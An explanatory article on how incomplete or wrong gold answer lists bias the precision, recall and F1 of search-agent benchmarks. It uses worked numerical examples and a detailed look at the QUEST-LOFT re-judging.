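# How an incomplete gold list distorts precision, recall and F1 scores of search agents

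## How a search agent is scored against a gold list

A search agent is a language model that uses a search tool to issue queries and open pages until it has an answer. Often the user wants a list, such as all clinical trials for mRNA vaccines that began in 2024. To test agents on this kind of exhaustive search, benchmark makers write questions and collect the correct answers to each in a gold list. A scoring program then compares the agent's answers with the gold list. The makers can miss correct answers, and when they do, the agent's scores are sometimes too low and sometimes too high.

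*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 research prompts, many of which ask for a complete list. One of them asks for players from the NBA draft who averaged more than 15 points a game. Its gold list omits Sasha Vezenkov, who qualifies through a season in the EuroLeague, the top European club competition. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, found the omission while auditing questions for a new test suite. They report no agent's answer to the original question, but under the scoring rule, Vezenkov would count as an error if an agent returned him.

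### The metrics, on a list of eight

The true set contains all answers that satisfy the question, whether or not anyone knows them. Its size is N, and the size of the gold list is G.

Gupta and colleagues have a toy question that keeps the arithmetic small: list the planets of the Solar System. The true set has eight members. Suppose that the gold list has the same eight, and that an agent returns Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Neptune and Pluto. A true positive (TP) is a returned item that is on the list, and there are six. A false positive (FP) is a returned item that is not on the list; here that is Pluto. A false negative (FN) is a list item that the agent failed to return, so Mercury and Uranus make two. The usual scores follow from these counts:

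- Precision is the share of the returned items that are on the list, TP / (TP + FP). Here it is 6/7, or 0.86.
- Recall is the share of the list that the agent returned, TP / (TP + FN). Here it is 6/8, or 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.80. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so an agent cannot reach a good F1 by flooding the answer with guesses.
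- Exact match is 1 if the returned set and the gold list are identical and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0.

DeepSearchQA computes precision, recall and F1 for each prompt and averages them over all prompts. It ranks agents by F1 and calls exact match "fully correct". *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang et al., 2025) asks agents for whole tables. It applies the same formulas to rows and to single cells, and calls exact match the success rate.

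### From "not on the list" to "wrong"

If Neptune is missing from the gold list, the same answer from the agent has only five true positives, and two false positives instead of one. Precision and recall both fall to 5/7 (0.71). These are measured scores, computed against the gold list. The true scores, computed against the true set, are still 0.86 and 0.75. Neptune and Pluto are both extra finds, meaning answers that the agent returned but the list lacks. Only Neptune is a valid extra, meaning an extra find that is correct, but the scorer counts both as false positives. If the list were instead missing Uranus, which the agent never found, measured recall would rise from 6/8 to 6/7.

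The distortion comes from the step that matches returned items to the gold list. In DeepSearchQA, a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each returned item means the same as something on the list. It does not check whether the item satisfies the question, so any item without a match counts as incorrect. If an agent returns every listed answer plus one more, Gupta and colleagues label the response "Correct with Extraneous Answers" and treat it as hedging, even if the extra answer is correct.

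That inference is sound only when the gold list covers everything the question covers. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a benchmark of how language models reason from absent information, illustrates the same condition with a question about whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has a certain title. The evidence is a full index of the main track, and the title is not in it. The right answer is "unknown", because the paper could be in another track.

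Some benchmark makers separate unverified answers from wrong ones while they build their lists. The auditing agents for CMASS could not treat a failed search for evidence as a reason to include or exclude a candidate, and a single unresolved candidate was enough to block a question. *Table-as-Search* (2026), which tests agents on business searches among other things, keeps a list of known false positives alongside its reference answers. With both lists, a scorer could in principle distinguish answers that someone has checked and rejected from answers that nobody has checked, but the standard formulas treat them the same way.

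Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* that an agent that finds correct items the annotators missed is scored as if it had made them up, while an agent that misses the same items as the annotators loses nothing.

### Why lists for open-web questions have gaps

The likelihood of a gap in the gold list depends heavily on the question. One DeepSearchQA prompt asks for all countries with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. An annotator can confirm that this list is complete by checking every country. A single document that gives the full set of answers, or just its size, also lets an annotator confirm completeness. Many open-web questions have neither a set of candidates small enough to check in full nor such a document.

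In those cases the answers are scattered over pages that no one has collected. Wu and colleagues give this as the first of two reasons why complete lists cannot be compiled. The audits for CMASS support this for benchmarks built from a narrower range of sources. Where the makers had worked from Wikipedia, their sources could omit qualifying entities, so a wider search changed the answer even though the facts had not changed. *Table-as-Search* calls a full list "computationally infeasible" for searches such as finding companies by target market, product category and pricing strategy, and instead uses what several systems found and experts confirmed.

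Wu and colleagues' second reason is that annotators have no rule for when to stop. In a pilot, they asked whether the virtual singer KAF had ever hosted a radio show and, if so, which show had the most episodes. One annotator concluded that she had never hosted any, and another found one short series. A more systematic audit later found several series with many more episodes. This is a good illustration, but it is only one question, and Wu and colleagues support their claim that human-made lists are almost guaranteed to be incomplete more by argument than by any count.

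In the WideSearch study, Wong and colleagues gave ten people two questions each and let them use any tools and work until they felt confident that the answer was complete. Only four of the twenty tables (20%) matched the gold table exactly, and the average row-level F1 was 69.2%. Omissions explain only part of this, because a wrong cell also prevents an exact match, and any gaps in the gold tables would also have counted against the people. Still, confidence was clearly a poor guide to completeness. In a separate study of 100 tasks, annotators needed an average of 2.33 hours and 44 web pages per task. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark of the same type, notes that complete gold sets are expensive to build by hand and barely exist outside English.

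A gold list stays the same after its makers finish it, but the true set of answers may grow. DeepSearchQA tries to prevent this by tying prompts to a date or a fixed source, such as the 2020 census. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a listed answer can still go out of date when a source page changes or disappears, and that the dataset needs periodic manual review. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found some answers that had gone out of date, but also other answer sets that had been incomplete from the start.

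The last cause is an underspecified question, which more searching cannot fix. Vezenkov belongs on the list if a European season counts, and the auditors filed that question under underspecified sets. Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, had the same problem when they re-judged the answers to 100 questions about films and books, so they added a third verdict, "debatable", between match and no match. For "American medical novels set in the 1940's" they found no clear match and two debatable answers, *Hannibal Rising* and *Jewel*. They deleted debatable answers from both the gold list and the agent's list before scoring. That seems reasonable, since N depends on how one reads such a question.

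### Missing answers and matching failures

A correct answer can also count as an error when the list does contain it. Suppose that the planet list is complete but the agent writes "Terra", and the scorer fails to connect this with Earth. This is a matching failure. In a missing answer, by contrast, the list lacks the item under any name. The two lower precision by the same amount and otherwise behave differently:

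| Scoring the same seven planets | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list, all names matched | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Neptune missing from the list | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Complete list, "Terra" not matched with Earth | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

A matching failure adds two errors to the agent's score. When "Terra" is not matched to Earth on the gold list, "Terra" counts as a false positive and Earth counts as a false negative. Neptune adds only a false positive, because an item that is not on the list cannot be a false negative.

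Scoring against a gold list can mark many correct answers as wrong, either because they are worded differently from the listed answers or because they are missing from the list. *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework* (2021) describes a system for AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions with several valid answers each. The paper reports a manual check of 25 predictions, chosen at random from the 1,323 that were scored as wrong. Twenty of them were correct, of which 13 were listed answers in different words and seven were valid answers that the annotators had not listed. The sample is tiny and the system is old, so these percentages should not be applied to other systems.

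Since then scorers have become much better at matching. *ListQA* (2026) prompts its judge model to accept "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung", and a first name alone where the question makes the surname obvious. WideSearch uses a language model to align the names in the agent's table with those in the gold table before it compares rows. Wong and colleagues checked their automatic scoring against human experts on 200 responses and found agreement of about 98%. This agreement doesn't show whether the gold table is missing answers, because the experts also judged the responses against that table.

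Better matching cannot identify correct answers that are missing from the gold list. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) distinguishes "equivalent" answers, which express the gold answer's meaning in other words, from "alternative-correct" answers, which are factually correct but neither imply the gold answer nor are implied by it. However good a judge is, if it only compares meanings it will find no match for an alternative-correct answer, so someone has to check the fact. In the QUEST-LOFT work, the model returns document identifiers, each of which stands for one film or book, so spelling cannot affect the matching. Scales and colleagues still found that some supposed precision errors were correct answers missing from the gold list.

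### The gold list has a recall of its own

If the gold list came from a search, one can score it like any other search. Gold-list recall, g, is the share of the true set that is on the gold list. When every listed answer is correct, g = G/N. The planet list without Neptune has a gold-list recall of 7/8, or 0.88.

The list's recall belongs to the benchmark and is the same for every agent tested, whereas an agent's recall describes how much that agent found. The two are easy to confuse because a measured recall of 0.9 sounds as if the agent found nine tenths of all the answers, when it found nine tenths of the listed ones. The list's recall equals G/N only if every entry on the list is correct. For a QUEST-LOFT question about Soviet crime films not made in Russia, Scales and colleagues rejected all three films on the original list, so G was 3 but the list's recall was not 3/N.

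G is easy to count, but N is hard to determine because anyone who knew all the true answers would have put them on the list. For questions where completeness is judged by searching, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues describe their acceptance of a list as a best-effort judgment. To guarantee that a list is complete, they would have to check all 553 million documents in their collection.

Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking a different kind of question. Their benchmark, VERITAS, gives the agent a hash, a short code that is easy to compute from a piece of text but infeasible to reverse. The agent might have to search all the models one organisation has published on a website for the one whose name produces that code. It still has to go through the candidates, but the scorer can check the answer by computing its hash instead of relying on an annotator's list. Users do not search by hash,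 however, and for the questions they do ask, N usually stays unknown and g has to be estimated.

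## A worked example: 100 true answers, 80 of them on the list

Suppose we know that a question has N = 100 true answers. The gold list holds 80 of them and nothing else, so the list's recall g is 0.8. An agent returns 75 answers, 60 of them correct. Its true precision is 60/75 = 0.80, its true recall is 60/100 = 0.60 and its true F1 is 0.686.

The benchmark's scores will usually be different, because they depend on how many of the agent's 60 correct answers are on the list. At least 40 must be, since only 20 true answers are off the list. The measured F1 is 0.516 if 40 are on the list and 0.774 if all 60 are.

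### What happens to precision and recall

The agent returns A answers, of which c are correct and h (for hits) are on the list. Every listed answer is correct in this example, so h is at most c. The listed share, q = h/c, is the share of the agent's correct answers that are on the list.

| | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | c/A | h/A |
| Recall | c/N | h/G |

Since h = q × c, the precision formula is short:

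measured precision = h/A = (q × c)/A = q × true precision

With an incomplete list, measured precision is either right or too low, because some correct answers may be counted as wrong. A wrong answer counts as a true positive only if the list mistakenly includes it.

For recall, the gap changes both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The agent loses some hits, but it also has fewer answers to find. With G = g × N:

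measured recall = h/G = (q × c)/(g × N) = (q/g) × true recall

If q equals g, the two changes cancel and measured recall is correct. It is too high if q is larger than g and too low if q is smaller.

The same result has a second form that is easier to reason with. Split the true answers into the G on the list and the N − G that are missing from it. The agent finds some share of the listed answers, which is its measured recall, and some share of the missing ones, which is its off-list recall u. In total it finds c = (measured recall × G) + (u × (N − G)) correct answers. Dividing by N gives:

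true recall = g × measured recall + (1 − g) × u

True recall is therefore an average of the two shares, weighted by the size of each group. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet et al., 2015) uses the same weighted average in one of its proofs. The paper covers classifiers that sort examples into positives and negatives when only some of the positives are labelled. Those labelled positives correspond to the gold list.

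Measured recall minus true recall equals (1 − g) × (measured recall − u). So measured recall is too high exactly when the agent finds a smaller share of the off-list answers than of the listed ones. The error can't be larger than 1 − g, which is 0.20 here.

### The same agent with 48, 60 or 40 hits

| | Listed share (q) | Off-list recall (u) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | | | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.686 |
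| Measured, 48 hits | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.619 |
| Measured, 60 hits | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.774 |
| Measured, 40 hits | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.533 | 0.50 | 0.516 |

With 48 hits, the agent has found 60% of the listed answers and 60% of the missing ones. Measured recall is right, because 48/80 equals 60/100. Measured precision is a fifth lower than true precision, because the 12 valid extras count as false positives alongside the 15 real errors. If omissions are random, this is the expected result on average. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, find the same difference between the two metrics. When all the labels are correct and the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, one can estimate recall directly from the labelled positives. Estimating precision also requires the share of positives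 among the unlabelled examples.

With 60 hits, the agent has found nothing that the annotators missed. Measured precision is correct, but measured recall is too high by 0.15. This could happen if the annotators and the agent use the same search engine and stop at the same prominent pages. The measured scores are the best of the three sets, and the error in recall can't be detected from them.

With 40 hits, the agent has found only half of the listed answers but all 20 of the missing ones. An agent that searched registries or foreign-language pages that the annotators never opened might get roughly this result. Scoring counts the 20 unlisted answers as false positives, for a total of 35, although only 15 of the agent's answers are wrong.

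The row with 48 hits may not be realistic. A similar problem arises in recommender systems, where the known positives are items that people have rated. According to *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (2020), recall is unbiased if the ratings for relevant items are missing at random, but this is unlikely in practice, because relevance is not the only influence on what people choose to consume or rate. The same doubt applies to a list that people compiled by searching, because some answers are easier for anyone to find, and that pushes q above g.

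People sometimes call scores measured against an incomplete list conservative, meaning that they err on the low side. *Combining guilt-by-association and guilt-by-profiling to predict Saccharomyces cerevisiae gene function* calls its precision and recall figures on yeast genes conservative because they count only known annotations as true. The description always fits precision, but it fits recall only if the predictor finds unknown annotations at least as often as known ones, which can't be assumed without checking.

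Even when omissions are random, q equals g only on average. Suppose a smaller question has 10 true answers, 8 of them listed, and an agent finds 6 of the 10. If the two unlisted answers are a random pair, there is a one in three chance that the agent found both, which gives a measured recall of 0.50. There is a 53% chance that it found one, which gives 0.625, and a 13% chance that it found neither, which gives 0.75. These average out to the true recall of 0.60, but the score on a single short list can be well off even without a systematic cause.

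### Why F1 can err in either direction

F1 combines a metric that can only fall with one that can move either way. To see which effect wins, it helps to write F1 with counts. The harmonic mean of h/A and h/G simplifies to:

measured F1 = 2h/(A + G)

and in the same way true F1 = 2c/(A + N). Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, write the F-measure in this form too, with shares of the dataset in place of counts. Dividing the first expression by the second gives:

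measured F1 / true F1 = q × (A + N)/(A + G)

The factor q lowers the score, because the agent gets no credit for its valid extras. The fraction raises it, because the list is shorter than the true set and the agent has fewer answers to miss. The two cancel at the break-even value:

q = (A + G)/(A + N)

For the agent in the example, this is 155/175, or 0.886, which is 53.1 hits out of 60. With 53 hits, the measured F1 is 0.684, just below the true 0.686, and with 54 it is 0.697.

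The break-even value always lies between g and 1. There is therefore a stretch where recall is already too high but F1 is still too low:

| Hits | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 47 | too low | too low | too low |
| 48 | too low | right | too low |
| 49 to 53 | too low | too high | too low |
| 54 to 59 | too low | too high | too high |
| 60 | right | too high | too high |

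If omissions are random, F1 is too low on average. For this agent it is too low nearly every time, because a random choice of 20 omissions leaves the agent with 44 to 52 hits in more than 95% of cases. If a benchmark's F1 scores are too high, its omissions almost certainly overlap with the answers the agents miss.

The break-even value also depends on how many answers the agent returns. An agent that returns 20 answers breaks even at 100/120 = 0.833, and one that returns 300 breaks even at 380/400 = 0.95. If both have a listed share of 0.9, F1 is too high for the first agent and too low for the second.

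The break-even value depends on A/N, which equals true recall divided by true precision. An agent with high precision and low recall therefore has a low break-even value, so its F1 is more easily inflated. Protein databases are incomplete in a similar way, because biologists keep discovering new functions for proteins already listed. *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction* (Jiang, Clark and colleagues, 2014) shows that adding new annotations to the reference data can raise or lower a predictor's F-measure, depending partly on its precision and recall.

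Ramola and colleagues work through a case with much larger gaps. Their classifier scores each example and predicts "positive" above a cutoff. Its best F-measure is 0.77 against the true labels and 0.30 against the incomplete ones. The labelled set contains only a quarter of the true positives, and a quarter of its entries are false, so part of the drop comes from wrong labels rather than missing ones. They then ran similar tests on 14 real datasets, hiding known labels, and again the best measured F-measure was well below the true one.

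In the worked case the best cutoff also moved, from 0.19 to 0.50, so someone who tuned the classifier on the incomplete labels would make it too cautious. Search agents face the same problem when they decide whether to include a doubtful answer. Adding an answer raises the expected F1 only if its chance of counting as correct is more than half the current F1. To maximise F1 against the true set, the agent in the example should include any candidate with a better than 34% chance of being correct. Against the gold list with 48 hits, a candidate needs a 31% chance of being on the list, which means a 39% chance of being correct if only 80% of true answers are listed. The difference is modest at g = 0.8, but a developer who optimises measured F1 will train the agent to leave out answers that users would want.

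### A perfect agent, and one that beats it

Now take an agent that returns all 100 true answers and nothing else. It has 80 hits, so its measured recall is 1.0, but its measured precision is only 0.80. A perfect agent always measures a precision of g and a recall of 1, and its F1 is:

2g/(1 + g)

This comes to 0.889 with g = 0.8, 0.947 with g = 0.9, and 0.667 if the list held only half of the true answers. When a benchmark averages F1 over many questions, as Gupta and colleagues do, the perfect agent scores slightly lower if some lists are less complete than others. If one list is complete and another has a recall of 0.6, their average recall is still 0.8, but the perfect agent's average F1 falls to 0.875.

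The ceiling applies to the perfect agent only. A worse agent can score above it:

| The agent returns | True precision | True recall | True F1 | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 80 listed answers | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.889 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| All 100 true answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.889 |

Each agent's measured F1 equals the other's true F1. If the agent with 80 answers finds the other 20 one by one, each new answer raises its true F1 and lowers its measured F1.

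This is an extreme case, because an agent would have to miss exactly what the annotators missed. But a ranking can also reverse when the omissions are unrelated to what either agent finds. Suppose a cautious agent returns 55 answers, of which 50 are correct, and a more thorough one returns 115, of which 70 are correct. The thorough agent has a slightly higher true F1, 0.651 against 0.645. If the list holds 80% of each agent's correct answers, the measured F1 is 0.593 for the cautious agent and 0.574 for the thorough one. The thorough agent's score falls further because it returned more answers. Benchmark rankings often depend on differences as small as the one between the true scores, though many users might not care about them.

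Claesen and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulated comparison of two classifiers. Their metric was the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives. When they treated all unlabelled examples as negative, the second model led by 73.2% to 72.5%. When they assumed that 10% of the unlabelled examples were positive, the first model led by 75.5% to 74.7%. They assumed that the known positives were a random sample, so the reversal doesn't depend on the models and the labels missing the same examples.

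The most direct test comes from knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between entities. A completion model predicts the missing links by ranking candidate answers to a query. In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) needed a graph with no missing facts to measure true scores, so they generated an artificial family tree with 6,004 people and 192,532 facts, using a reasoning program to derive every relation. They removed facts at random and tested 18 models against both the full and the reduced data. With a quarter of the facts removed, one model scored better than a rival on the full data but worse on the reduced data throughout a whole stretch of its training.

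They also tried non-random omissions, using one trained model's predictions to choose which facts to remove and testing the other models on what remained. Models of equal true strength then had measured scores that were further apart. Relations in a family tree are far more regular than those on the open web, and the models were rankers scored with a different metric, so the size of these effects won't carry over to search agents. The experiment does show that the reversal happens with real models, not only in constructed examples.

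### Why the bias matters more as agents improve

When an agent is poor, most of its apparent errors are real. As it improves, the real errors disappear and the valid extras remain. Under the random-omission assumption, a share 1 − g × (true precision) of the returned answers counts as wrong, and (1 − g) × (true precision) are valid extras. With g = 0.8 the proportions are as follows:

| True precision | Answers scored as wrong | Of these, actually correct |
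|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.80 | 36% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 24% | 79% |
| 1.00 | 20% | 100% |

A developer who studies the first agent's false positives will mostly find real mistakes to fix. But for an agent with a true precision of 0.95, almost four out of five false positives are correct answers, and training the agent to avoid them would make it worse.

The gap between true and measured F1 also grows as true F1 rises. For an agent whose true precision and recall are equal, random omissions at g = 0.8 lower F1 by one ninth. An agent with a true F1 of 0.30 loses 0.033, and one with 0.90 loses 0.10. A nine-point improvement in true F1 therefore raises measured F1 by only eight points.

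A strong agent also can't benefit from gaps in the list the way a weaker one can. The agent with 60 correct answers might have had all of them on the list, but an agent with 95 has at least 15 that are not. If an agent returns no wrong answers and finds at least 90 of the 100, its measured F1 is too low, whichever of its answers are on the list. (The exact threshold is a true recall of √g, here 0.894.) Some weaker agents' scores may be too high, so measured F1 can understate the strong agents' lead or even rank a weaker agent above a stronger one.

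An incomplete gold list distorts knowledge-graph metrics more than it distorts F1. Yang and colleagues analyse the mean reciprocal rank, which scores an answer 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. They asked a trained model which sports were in the 1956 Summer Olympics. The graph had two answers for the test, swimming and sailing, and the model ranked four other sports above them, for a score of 0.20. All four were also in the Games, and adding the missing sports to the answers raised the score to 0.82.

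A few valid answers missing from the list can push every listed answer down if they rank at the top, and a better model puts more of them there. In the formula that Yang and colleagues derive for random omissions, the expected score grows only with the logarithm of the model's strength. For a query with 43 true answers, 35% of them missing from the list, the formula gives about 0.19 for a model that recognises 70% of the answers and 0.22 for a perfect one. Measured F1 rises more between the same two models. If the weaker model also had a precision of 70%, its measured F1 on this query would be 0.55, against 0.79 for the perfect model. F1 is therefore the better of the two metrics for incomplete lists, though even a perfect agent scores below 1.

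### How much one can infer about true recall

In practice nobody sees q or u. Suppose that a benchmark maker has a good estimate of g, say 0.8, and an agent measures a recall of 0.60. The formula for true recall then has one unknown, u, which can be anything from 0 to 1:

- If the agent found none of the missing answers, its true recall is 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48.
- If it found all of them, its true recall is 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68.

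The width of this range is always 1 − g. If g were 0.5, the same measured recall of 0.60 would be compatible with a true recall anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80. The measured value is above the middle of the range, and true recall can be lower than it.

A small number of extra finds can narrow the range of possible true scores. The agent with 48 hits returned 75 answers, so it has 27 extra finds, enough to include all 20 missing answers. Its true precision could be from 0.64 to 0.91 and its true F1 from 0.55 to 0.78. If it had returned only 55 answers, it would have seven extra finds, and its true recall could not exceed 0.55. With no extra finds, its true recall would be exactly 0.48. A measured precision of 1.0 is a warning sign for recall because the agent found none of the answers missing from the list.

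At g = 0.8, an agent with a measured recall of 0.70 has a true recall between 0.56 and 0.76, which overlaps with the range for a measured recall of 0.60. The higher-scoring agent is certain to have the higher true recall only if the measured recalls differ by more than (1 − g)/g, or 0.25. This margin covers the worst case, in which the lower-scoring agent finds all the missing answers and the other finds none. Agents that use similar models and the same search tool probably have similar values of u, so smaller differences between them may well be real, though the scores alone don't show that their values of u are similar.

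Adding more questions reduces only random error. Yang and colleagues calculate that, with random omissions, it takes at least 1,140 test queries to tell apart two models with strengths of 0.70 and 0.75 while keeping the risk of picking the wrong one under 5%. For a difference of 0.01, it takes 28,500. When omissions are related to what a model predicts, the expected score shifts, and adding queries doesn't correct it. They give the example of a graph whose makers have already used a model to fill some gaps. The facts still missing tend to be ones that models of that type miss, so such models score too well. A gold list that its makers extended with one kind of agent would favour similar agents for the same reason.

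All of these ranges also require a value for g. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) still describes the number of missing facts in real knowledge graphs as unknown and counts this among the main obstacles to accurate evaluation. A person can find true precision without g by checking the agent's 27 extra finds. If 12 are confirmed, c is 48 + 12 = 60 and true precision is 60/75 = 0.80, whatever the value of N. The check also shows that the agent found 12 answers missing from the list, but we need an estimate of N to tell whether the list was missing 20 answers or 200.

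## QUEST-LOFT: re-judging the answers that had been marked wrong

In November 2025, Scales and colleagues at Google DeepMind checked by hand the answers that systems had found but the gold list didn't include, for the whole QUEST-LOFT test set. They also re-judged the answers on the list.

### Lists made from Wikipedia categories

The questions come from *QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023), a larger dataset of 3,357 questions built from Wikipedia's category names. A program combined up to three categories into a query, such as Indian sport films minus films about cricket. The pages whose editor-assigned categories matched the query became the gold list. Crowdworkers then rewrote the query in ordinary English. For films and books, they also checked the listed answers against the Wikipedia pages, and about 24% failed and were removed. This check couldn't add answers that were missing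 from the lists.

When an editor forgets to add a category to a page, gold lists can omit correct answers or include wrong ones. A science-fiction film without the science-fiction tag is missing from every list that requires the tag. More answers are lost when a question combines categories. If three categories each hold 90% of the pages that belong in them, and the omissions are independent, their intersection holds only about 73% of the pages it should. A cricket film without a cricket tag, however, wrongly stays on the list of Indian sport films that are not about cricket.

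Malaviya and colleagues knew about the missing answers and tried to measure them by re-judging a sample of their best system's errors. Of the supposed false positives, 28.8% were relevant, and nearly all of these (97.7%) were missing from the list because of gaps in the categories. A larger share of the false negatives were real errors. For films and books, 91.1% of the answers that the system had missed belonged on the list, compared with 81.4% for plants and animals, where crowdworkers had not checked the entries.

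Their system's average precision was 0.165, but if 28.8% of all its answers marked wrong were correct, its precision would be about 0.41. This estimate is rough because the sample also included documents that the system's search step had ranked too high. They thought it infeasible to check all 325,505 entities in the collection for every question.

### Re-judging 100 questions

QUEST-LOFT is much smaller. It belongs to LOFT, a suite of tests for models that can read very long inputs, and it has 100 test questions and passages about only 328 entities. For each question, Scales and colleagues gathered the original gold answers and everything that their systems had returned. They checked each candidate against the passages, the full Wikipedia article and outside sources such as IMDb, and rated it a match, debatable or no match. Three of the revised questions, slightly shortened, are:

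| Question | Match | Debatable | Rejected from the original list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-history books about communism | *Brothers*, *Red Diapers*, *The God that Failed*, *To Live*, *We the Living* | *Chronicle of a Blood Merchant*, *Faith*, *Lost City Radio*, *Ten Days That Shook the World* | *Is Democracy Possible?*, *The Blind Owl* |
| Non-supernatural fantasy films about televised people | *Millennium Actress* | *Being John Malkovich* | *Anchorman*, *Bubba Ho-Tep* |
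| NBC films about ideologies, set in outer space | none | none | *Undercover with the KKK* |

The last question had only one listed answer, and it was wrong, so the correct response is an empty list. Crowdworkers may have introduced the error when they reworded the query. The program had already fixed the answers, so if the rewording changed the query's meaning, the listed answers would fit a different question.

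The 100 revised questions have 26 rejected answers, spread over 21 questions, and 39 debatable ones, spread over 27. Twelve questions have no clear match left. The number of previously missing answers is harder to establish, because the revised lists don't distinguish new matches from old ones.

The revised lists may also have gaps. If an answer was not on the original list and no system returned it, nobody judged it. The search for candidates was fairly wide, with 18 configurations, some of which checked each of the 40 documents retrieved for a question separately. But they all used Gemini 1.5 models, which may miss the same answers. Judging every entity for every question would have closed this gap, but it would have required 32,800 decisions.

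### From 0.28 to 0.50

LOFT's main metric for these questions is subspan exact match. On QUEST-LOFT, a response scores 1 if it includes every listed answer and 0 otherwise. Unlike ordinary exact match, this metric ignores extra answers, so an agent can score well by returning too many. One configuration using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.94 on it with a precision of only 0.55.

Scales and colleagues compare their results with the published ones for two simple baselines on Gemini 1.5 Pro:

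| Subspan exact match | Published | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus in the prompt | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Retrieved documents in the prompt | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The failure rate fell from 72% to 50% for the first baseline and from 65% to 45% for the second, a relative drop of about 31% in both cases. The researchers conclude that a third or more of the original "errors" had incorrect or debatable gold answers.

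Answers missing from the gold list can't explain any of this rise. Adding a true answer to the list gives the agent one more item to find, and the metric never penalised extra answers, so completing a list can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. The rise must come from removing entries or from changes to the experiment.

The removed entries could account for all of the gain. Scored against the original lists, an agent that returned every clear match and nothing else would have failed all 21 questions with a rejected answer and another four where every listed answer was debatable, so it could not have scored above 0.75. The 12 questions with no clear match may matter most, because the metric requires a response to include everything on the list, and any response does that when the list is empty. If the revised scoring gave full marks for these questions, they could contribute up to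 12 of the 22 points that the first baseline gained. They can't have counted as failures, because then no configuration could have scored 0.94.

But the experiment changed as well. Scales and colleagues re-implemented both baselines with minor modifications. They merged passages from the same Wikipedia page, which LOFT had treated as separate documents, after observing that the split made the task harder for the model. Some of the improvement probably comes from this. Isolating the effect of the list would require scoring the same responses against both versions, but all their results use the revised one. So "a third or more" is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, and with only 100 questions the figure would be imprecise anyway.

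Gemini 1.5 Pro is also long out of date, so these scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform. But the faults in the original lists don't depend on the model, and a perfect agent would also score at most 0.75.

### How wrong answers on the list affect the scores

The formulas in the worked example assumed that every listed answer was correct. A wrong entry has a different effect from a missing one: an agent that rightly leaves it out gets a false negative, which lowers its measured recall. Suppose that a question has ten true answers and that an agent returns exactly those ten. Its measured scores depend on the list:

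| Gold list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten true answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eight true answers | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| All ten, plus two wrong ones | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Eight true answers and two wrong ones | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last list lowers the perfect agent's score the most, but you can't detect the problem from its length, because it has ten entries for ten true answers.

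Wrong entries on the list can also make measured precision too high. If an agent returns the ten true answers and the two wrong ones on the third list, its precision, recall and F1 all measure 1.00, although its true precision is 0.83. This could happen when an agent relies on the same source as the people who made the list. QUEST's documents leave out the category labels to prevent this, but an agent on the open web can usually read those labels.

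The two faults can also cancel out. If an agent finds six of the ten true answers, all of them listed, its true recall is 0.6. Against the list of eight true answers, its measured recall is 6/8, or 0.75. Adding two wrong answers to the list lowers it to 6/10, which is correct. Deleting those wrong entries without looking for the missing ones would therefore make the agent's measured recall less accurate.

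### What to do with debatable answers

Debatable answers are common enough on QUEST-LOFT that their treatment matters. The question about communism has five clear matches and four debatable books, so N is anywhere from five to nine. Suppose that an agent returns the five clear matches and two of the debatable books:

| Debatable answers count as | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
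| Correct | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Neither (deleted from both lists) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Scales and colleagues used deletion, which avoids penalizing an agent for a reasonable reading of the question. Here, though, deletion gives a higher score than either fixed reading, because it removes the part of the question on which the agent was inconsistent. The original scoring had no such exemption, which is another reason to be careful when comparing the revised scores with the published ones.

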